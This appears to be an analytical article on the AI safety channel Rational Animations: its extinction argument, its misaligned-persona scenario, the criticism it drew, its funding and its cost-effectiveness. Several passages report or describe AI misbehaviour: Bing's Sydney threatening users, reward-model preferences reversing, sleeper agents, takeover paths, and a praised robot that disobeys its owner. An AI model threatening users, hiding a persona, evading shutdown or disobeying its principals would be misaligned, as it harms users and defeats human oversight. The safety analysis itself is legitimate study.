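More recent research suggests that a reward can reverse without a coding error. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a modern reward model on 1,000 harmful preferences from one subject area. Its preferences then reversed in seven other areas, more completely than those of its underlying language model did after training on the same data. Developers use reward models to train other systems, so a small batch of bad data could do disproportionate damage.

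### The extinction argument

Rational Animations made its most direct case about extinction in *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?*, released on 2 May 2025 in partnership with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for governments to act on extinction risk. Arthur Frost wrote the script with Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, adapting a longer text, *The Compendium*, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback. The video ends with a call for viewers to join ControlAI's campaign, and it led some of them to email legislators.

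Frost and Miotti trace the growth of AI abilities from GPT-2, which could answer short factual questions, to the models of 2025, which could write whole applications. They then extend this trend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do anything a human could do on a computer. They argue that it doesn't matter whether AI really thinks, since chess programs beat world champions whether or not they understand chess. They also point out that predictions that progress will stall have kept failing.

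This first step has the best evidence, and its more cautious parts are now out of date. In May 2025 the narrator asked whether AI could write a research paper and answered "not yet, but eventually". AI has since proved the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Scott Aaronson (October 2026), OpenAI released the proof that month, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. AI still can't do everything a person can do on a computer. OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company reported on in November 2026.

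Next, AGI starts improving AI. Frost and Miotti say progress will probably accelerate, because each innovation makes AI better at finding the next. AI was already contributing to its own development in 2025 and contributes much more now, but whether this leads to an explosion depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the last. If each new generation also takes three times as much work, the gaps between generations grow by half each time and progress slows. If it takes only one and a half times as much work, each gap is three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many generations fit into four times the length of the first gap. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and physical limits would eventually stop the acceleration in the second.

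A video released four weeks later, on 31 May 2025, treats this question more carefully. Allen Liu was its main scriptwriter. It covers a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who uses formulas from economics to estimate when AI will automate all human mental work and how fast the change will happen. The estimates depend on the inputs, but a skeptic can see which ones to dispute.

The third step is superintelligence, which Frost and Miotti define as AI more capable than all of humanity combined. They give good reasons to expect AI to pass individual humans. Its owners can copy it onto more computers, it reads and writes much faster than people do, and one copy can share an improvement with the rest. AI also kept getting better at chess after reaching human level. But chess has an exact score and practicing it takes almost no resources, while many scientific questions require slow experiments.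 The claim that a million fast copies would outdo all of humanity is a conjecture.

Beyond that, the narrator describes "incomprehensible machine gods" limited only by the laws of physics. Rational Animations supports this by noting that a smartphone has a million times the memory of the Apollo mission's computer, and that DNA stores information another million times more densely. This shows that technology can still improve a great deal, but not that AI will reach the physical limit. The narrator assumes that self-improvement continues until no improvements remain, but it could stop earlier if the next improvement takes too many resources or someone shuts the AI down.

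Finally, humanity dies out because the machines have other uses for the world. People who build a skyscraper over an anthill don't hate the ants. The comparison shows how indifference can kill, but it assumes that the AI will care about us as little as builders care about ants. Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization are reasons to expect an AI's goals to be somewhat wrong, but the video gives no further argument that the AI would be completely indifferent to us. An AI with imperfect goals might still value people enough to leave them alive.

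The narrator is careful to say that extinction is avoidable and that the timing is uncertain, but calls it "the default path". In the less careful opening, the narrator quotes the 2023 statement in which scientists and company leaders called reducing extinction risk a global priority. The narrator then asks why so many of them "expect this", though people can think a risk deserves priority without expecting it to happen.

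Frost and Miotti want to slow or stop the race until people know how to control such systems, and they complain that it has no brakes. This was still largely true in the United States in November 2026, when Dario Amodei, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", was only proposing that the government get the power to block risky training.

### Misaligned personas

The May video says little about how an AI might come to have hostile or alien goals. In a video from 19 July 2025, Rational Animations describes one way this could happen, in which superhuman AIs develop misaligned personas. It compares them to "Sydney", the persona that Microsoft's Bing Chat developed shortly after its release. The channel presents this as one plausible route to extinction among many.

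The starting point is that a language model really can write as many different characters, and that training it to be a helpful assistant doesn't remove the others. Sydney insulted and threatened some users in early 2023, although nobody at Microsoft had asked for that. The reversed reward models are further evidence that a little training in one area can change a system's behavior in others.

The rest of the scenario is conjecture. Sydney misbehaved openly, and Microsoft quickly restricted it. To cause extinction, a persona like that would have to belong to a far more capable AI, last long enough to carry out a plan, and either escape notice or be too powerful to stop. The deliberately trained sleeper agents make a hidden persona somewhat more believable, but neither they nor Sydney came close to having the necessary abilities.

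### Complaints about the ControlAI video

The ControlAI video drew the sharpest criticism on LessWrong. One complaint was about an outdated passage on leading AI companies. In a May 2025 reply, listed in *All of Writer's Comments + Replies*, Writer admitted that the team had written the passage before the Chinese company DeepSeek became a "top lab" and had failed to update it. The passage was most likely the claim that the founders of every top AI company have spoken out about extinction. That claim was doubtful for other reasons too. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* describes an industry in which some developers are terrified of their own work, others push ahead regardless, and even Sam Altman of OpenAI has begun to play down the risk in public.

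Another dispute was about sending viewers to a single campaign group, ControlAI. Writer accepted that a general section on what to do would probably have aged better, because it wouldn't tie the video to one organization's reputation, and asked whether the objection was to ControlAI in particular. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he would avoid such endorsements in general, and that he also distrusted ControlAI's earlier campaign to ban deepfakes because he suspected the group cared less about deepfakes than about slowing AI down. He argued that viewers who followed the link might later feel used, which would make it harder to cooperate on extinction risk.

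ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* ran from December 2023 to June 2024 and won the support of 64 British legislators. It presents deepfakes as a harm in their own right, through fraud, sexual imagery and misinformation. A campaign representative told Habryka that he had never sent them a proper case for his criticisms. Habryka's suspicion about motives is hard to check from outside, but his general point doesn't depend on it. When the channel endorses a group, viewers' trust comes to depend on what the group does later, which the channel can't control.

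The third complaint was about mathematics. The narrator says that AI training draws on "fundamental principles of computation" which suggest that a large enough model could do any intellectual task humans can, while the screen shows the universal approximation theorem (UAT). This is roughly the result that a neural network with enough units can imitate any continuous function as closely as you like.

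Commenters explained why this doesn't support the narrator's claim. Polynomials can do the same, and nobody expects them to become generally intelligent. The theorem doesn't establish whether a network trained on some examples will do well on new ones, which matters much more. It also allows the network to be absurdly large. A table listing the right answer for every possible 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white image would need 2⁷⁸⁴ entries (about 10²³⁶), and in the worst case the theorem's network is no more practical than the table. One commenter suggested a better argument, that a network of reasonable size can carry out anything a computer can do efficiently. Even so, training might never find that network.

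The first critic called the passage dishonest, then withdrew the word. Some months later, after August 2025, Writer said the criticism seemed "broadly correct" and called the passage an honest mistake, but said the script's main author had still disagreed in May. The error had got through several rounds of feedback on the script and storyboard. It barely weakens the larger argument, because the case for AGI rests on the record of AI progress, which has become stronger since.

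### Writer's own views on AI

Writer's comments on the forums are often more tentative than the videos. Around the start of 2024, Writer suggested using AI to improve software security, since stories of AI takeover often involve hacking. Writer hoped that defenders would have the advantage, reasoning that recognizing malicious software is usually easier than writing it. A reader replied that hacking mostly involves finding weaknesses in existing software, and was uneasy about training AI to do that.

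Some time before June 2024, Writer raised an objection to having AI do alignment research. An AI good enough to replace human alignment researchers would already be powerful and goal-directed, so by the time it existed it might be too late. Writer called this "maybe naive" and asked what others thought. AI has since done useful alignment research without disaster. In "Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures" (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues found that AI agents reduced ten failures, such as deception, in small models, and that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people already knew how to measure those failures, so Writer's worry still applies to more capable AI and to problems whose answers are hard to check.

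In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay on superintelligence. Writer's main worry afterward was that even if alignment is solved, the United States and China would each have a strong incentive to race ahead and build new weapons. Writer hoped the two countries could reach an agreement beforehand, but added that drawing attention to the problem might make it worse. Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would be too easy to break, because a lead of a few months could be decisive. One reader suggested that better surveillance technology might make promises easier to enforce, though a government could also abuse it.

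In February 2025, Writer reacted excitedly to a new paper. "Utility Engineering" had tested language models by having them choose between outcomes, and found that larger models chose more consistently. "LLMs are now utility maximisers? For real?" Writer asked. Habryka called it a bad paper that seemed written to spread on social media. Writer then passed on evidence that the order of the answer options sometimes affected a model's choice more than its supposed preferences did. "Utility Engineering" had averaged over different orders, but Writer took the effect of order as a sign that the preferences were weak at best.

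Writer soon felt "a little embarrassed" about the first reaction, though the paper had still changed Writer's mind somewhat. Writer suggested that a better test would check whether a model's stated preferences match its everyday answers and its actions when it has tools and a lot of freedom. This is a sensible standard, since a model can give consistent answers about its values without acting on them.

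Writer's most hopeful comment, made after August 2025, is about an episode of the anime *Pluto*. A robot butler works for a blind old pianist who is rude to it and forbids it to touch the piano. The robot wants to learn to play, so it disobeys, but it also goes out of its way to help him, and both end up better off. Writer thought an AI like this, which cares about people but has aims of its own, was "quite decent" as something to aim for, and that it resembled what Anthropic was trying to do. Writer acknowledged that opinions differ on whether anyone could build such an AI. It would also be harder to supervise than an obedient one, because people could no longer treat disobedience alone as a sign that something had gone wrong.

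## What the channel costs and whether its outreach helps AI safety

Rational Animations had received $4,395,132 in grants by September 2025. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, compared it with the other main YouTube channels about AI safety, and Abramovitch noted that it had spent more than all of them combined. The money has paid for some of the most polished videos on the subject, but there is much less evidence about how they affect viewers.

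### The grants

The channel started with a small grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund in April 2021. That November, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on global catastrophic risks, added two grants totaling $285,000. It had invited applications for projects that would get more people working to reduce such risks. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave $400,000, before FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, collapsed. Open Philanthropy gave another $1,000,000 in May 2023 for animation costs.

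Open Philanthropy originally listed the next grant as €2,740,000 over two years, then worth about $2.98 million. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, later listed it in *Rational Animations* (2024) as €1,370,000 (about $1.5 million), exactly half the original sum in euros, with a note that the amount changed in January 2025. Neither funder gave a reason.

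Open Philanthropy may have cut the grant, or it may have moved the second half to the channel's new American nonprofit, which had gained tax-exempt status three months earlier. The smaller figure fits better with the total funding the channel reported. With that figure, the large grants above add up to about $3.18 million, leaving about $1.2 million from other sources. With the original figure, they add up to $4.67 million, which exceeds the reported total. The unexplained $1.2 million could include a replacement grant, but that is a guess.

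Open Philanthropy does not seem to have announced any later grant to the channel. This is only weak evidence that it made none, because a commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* (2025) noticed that the funder's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. PlainCharity's *RATIONAL ANIMATIONS INC*, which relays American tax data, lists only $128,000 in revenue and $101,000 in assets for the nonprofit. That can't be a normal year's budget for a studio whose grants had averaged nearly $1 million a year.

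### Staff on the board

American tax authorities recognized Rational Animations as a nonprofit in October 2024. Its three directors, Ascani, Michela Biancini and Kristy Steffens, were all employees. Ascani, who posts as Writer, called the arrangement "not ideal" in a notice seeking at least two independent directors. One obvious difficulty is that a board of employees has to set its own members' pay. The new directors would handle such decisions, approve strategy and budgets, and review the organization's performance. The work is unpaid and takes about 10 to 30 hours a year.

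The notice is undated, but Writer probably posted it after the September 2025 cost study. It lists 450,000 subscribers and 32 million views for the channel, while the study's figures imply only 20 to 24 million views. By late October 2026, Ascani had not updated the notice to say whether anyone had joined.

### Counting minutes per dollar

Abramovitch and Chen wanted a measure that would let donors compare AI safety projects the way GiveWell compares health charities. They started with YouTube because its numbers are easy to get. Chen said AI safety videos had been among the most popular projects on Manifund, the funding platform that published the study, and he wanted better estimates of what such grants achieve. The study therefore comes from people who help fund other AI safety videos, though they published their spreadsheet and invited readers to enter their own numbers.

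The basic unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one person. Abramovitch multiplied each channel's viewer-minutes by three scores and divided by what the channel had cost, including the value of unpaid work:

- **Audience.** A random person anywhere in the world counts as 1. People with more influence, money or relevant talent count for more, and an audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
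- **Fidelity.** This covers how important the message is and how well it gets across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles. If you would trade two minutes of a video for one minute of his, it scores 0.5.
- **Message.** This runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the person doing the scoring wants viewers to hear. Someone who mainly wants people to take up careers in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development.

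Suppose a 15-minute video gets 500,000 views and the average viewer watches a third of it, for a total of 2.5 million viewer-minutes. If it scores 4 for audience, 0.4 for fidelity and 0.75 for message, the scores multiply to 1.2, which gives 3 million adjusted minutes. If the video cost $100,000, that is 30 adjusted minutes per dollar. With an audience score of 12, it would be 90.

Rational Animations came eighth, and Abramovitch gave its audience a score of 4, compared with 12 for Miles. It was also eighth on viewer-minutes per dollar without the scores. Michael Dickens, a commenter who reworked the spreadsheet, published rounded ratios that put the channel at a little under 30 viewer-minutes per dollar and AI in Context, the video channel of 80,000 Hours, at roughly 350. The study's first estimate for Miles was 31.6 million minutes for $1 million, or about 32 per dollar, so he and Rational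 Animations were almost level before the quality scores were applied.

Mox, a San Francisco workspace that was planning a fellowship for video creators, put the average for AI safety video at about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. Rational Animations gets perhaps a quarter of that, which is still better than advertising. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that a dollar spent promoting a video on YouTube buys about 8 viewer-minutes, not counting the cost of making the video. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar.

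### How far to trust the ranking

Where creators hadn't sent their own data, Abramovitch assumed that viewers watch 33% of a video. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and was in the ranking, thought this far too high for podcasts. His most-viewed podcasts averaged 12%, while a good 12-minute video reached about 40%. The assumption fits polished long videos well. In December 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that people had watched 29% and 35% of AI in Context's first two long videos. Even if every viewer had watched every Rational Animations video to the end, the channel would have received about 90 viewer-minutes per dollar, still far below AI in Context.

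Some of the other data was wrong. Trazzi showed that the study had understated the viewing time of his TikTok clips about tenfold. It had also credited one podcast with all 17 million views received by the organization that produces it, when the podcast itself had about one million. Miles found that he had received only about $300,000 in grants, and that the study had left out his many videos for another channel, Computerphile. By his count, the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15.

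Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the viewing figures but defended his cost figures. He argued that unpaid work should count as a cost because creators could have spent the time on something else, and that ignoring it would reward channels for putting off paying themselves. Counting it seems right for a donor deciding whether to support a project for years. Either way, the corrections would move Trazzi's TikTok clips from behind Rational Animations to well ahead of it on viewer-minutes per dollar, and Miles from almost level to well ahead.

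The quality scores are harder to defend. Abramovitch based Miles's high audience score partly on asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. All mentioned Miles first, and three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. But he had met about 46 of the 50 around Mox and at a local social event, and he acknowledged that this skewed the sample toward San Francisco and AI safety. Trazzi pointed out that Miles was also the earliest AI safety YouTuber and one of the few who appear on screen.

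By Abramovitch's own estimate, people often need one to three years of contact with these ideas before they change careers, so a survey of people already in the field favors older channels, whatever their videos are like. Someone who discovered the subject through Rational Animations in 2024 might not have shown up at Mox yet.

Dickens mainly objected to treating all minutes as equal. He suspected that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first, so he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Rational Animations got about 5, Miles 7 and AI in Context 36, while Trazzi's short TikTok clips got 217. Abramovitch asked in reply when anyone had acted on a video less than a minute long. He thought later minutes were worth only slightly less, and said he would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. That implies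 a minute of the long video is worth about 60% as much as a minute of the short one. The disagreement matters a lot for TikTok but makes little difference to Rational Animations, which came ninth out of ten on Dickens's list.

A more useful objection for potential donors is that the study measures average cost, when they need to know what the next dollar will buy, as Abramovitch acknowledged. Rational Animations has already paid to build a team, and its old videos keep gaining views at almost no extra cost. One reader guessed that each video costs about $100,000. The video made with ControlAI had 1.4 million views by September 2025, so at that price it would have received 14 views per dollar, nearly three times the channel's average. But it was a popular video, and the price is only a guess.

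The same reader loved the channel and showed its videos to groups of friends, who aren't all included in view counts, but was "gobsmacked" that it had spent over $4 million. The reader would probably rather fund AI in Context if it could keep making videos even a tenth as good as its first for $100,000. That first video will be hard to match, since its makers had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views and got 8.9 million. Their second got 2.7 million and cost $0.39 per hour watched, compared with $0.11 for the first. Both were far cheaper than Rational Animations' videos, which cost about $2 per hour watched, but two videos are weak evidence of how later ones will do.

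### Faces, voices and cartoon dogs

One way to lower the cost per view is to get more people to click. An EA Forum reader thought Rational Animations had the money and skill to make excellent videos but lacked a consistent brand. The reader argued that successful educational channels usually have one face or voice that viewers come to like, so Rational Animations should hide or remake the older videos that Miles didn't narrate. The reader also suggested dropping the cartoon dogs and cats, saying they made one video look as though a child had drawn it. Of eight videos from the previous year, the three with dogs or cats in their thumbnails had the fewest views.

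AI in Context's experience gives some support to using a familiar presenter, as it counts its host's charm and knowledge among the reasons for its success. The evidence against the animals is much weaker, because it comes from eight videos on different subjects, and the effect of a dog can't be separated from the effect of the topic. An easy way to settle the question would be to use YouTube's tool for showing different thumbnails to different viewers and comparing the clicks. Writer does not seem to have replied publicly.

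### Emails to legislators

Trazzi thought counting minutes was the wrong approach if the aim is to get people to act. He proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who take a specific action requested in the video. His best example was a video released on 30 May 2025 by a small channel called Siliconversations, about how viewers could email their representatives in 17 seconds with a tool made by ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views.

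The Rational Animations video made with ControlAI had about 18 times as many views, but Trazzi believed it had produced many fewer emails. If it produced fewer than 2,000 emails, that is less than one for every 700 views. Nobody has published the number, and Trazzi based his belief on conversations with people at ControlAI and Rational Animations.

The difference is believable because the two videos had different purposes. Siliconversations spent its whole video urging people to send an email, while Rational Animations spent most of its video explaining why AI might cause extinction and made its request at the end. If the goal was to get many emails to legislators that month, the short Siliconversations video was clearly the better use of money. But sending an email is a small action, and one person can send several.

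Trazzi warned that his own measure might be short-sighted. He described learning about one AI forecast through an interview, then the full text, then two videos, and understanding more each time. If someone changes careers after years of learning this way, no single video's count will show it, and several creators may deserve some of the credit. He therefore suggested comparing channels that do similar work, instead of ranking podcasts against animated stories. He also wanted to give extra weight to original ideas. Rational Animations might score lower on that basis because it adapts so many existing essays, although those essays will be new to viewers who have never heard of LessWrong.

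### Do the videos change minds?

The slower effects are the main case for a channel like this and the hardest to measure. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about extinction risk, responded to the study with survey results. The group had asked people whether they saw AI as an existential risk and showed them articles or videos. On average, 22% changed their minds in a lasting way. The group worked mostly in traditional media but had also tested some YouTube videos.

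From that rate, the group estimated that it had persuaded about 1.8 million people. This estimate is much less reliable than the survey because it relies mostly on newspapers' circulation figures, which the founder admitted might be too high, and many people who receive a newspaper never read a given article. The same problem would arise with YouTube, because people in a survey watch what the researchers give them, while viewers at home choose what to click and often leave after a few minutes.

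Another commenter had made an interactive video workshop about AI and asked participants before and after it how important they thought the AI revolution was. The share who compared it to the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to 40%. That is a large change, but the workshop required people to answer questions, and the second survey came immediately afterward, so it doesn't show how long the new opinion lasted.

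No published survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested Rational Animations' own videos. A fairly simple experiment would randomly assign people to watch one of the channel's videos or an unrelated one, then ask about their beliefs and actions several months later. A modest test would cost little compared with a video, which costs around $100,000.

80,000 Hours said that it, too, lacked good data on who was watching its AI in Context videos or whether they changed viewers' behavior. It guessed that an hour of watching was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. If that range applied to Rational Animations, its $2 per hour watched would be equivalent to $6 to $600 per hour of reading.
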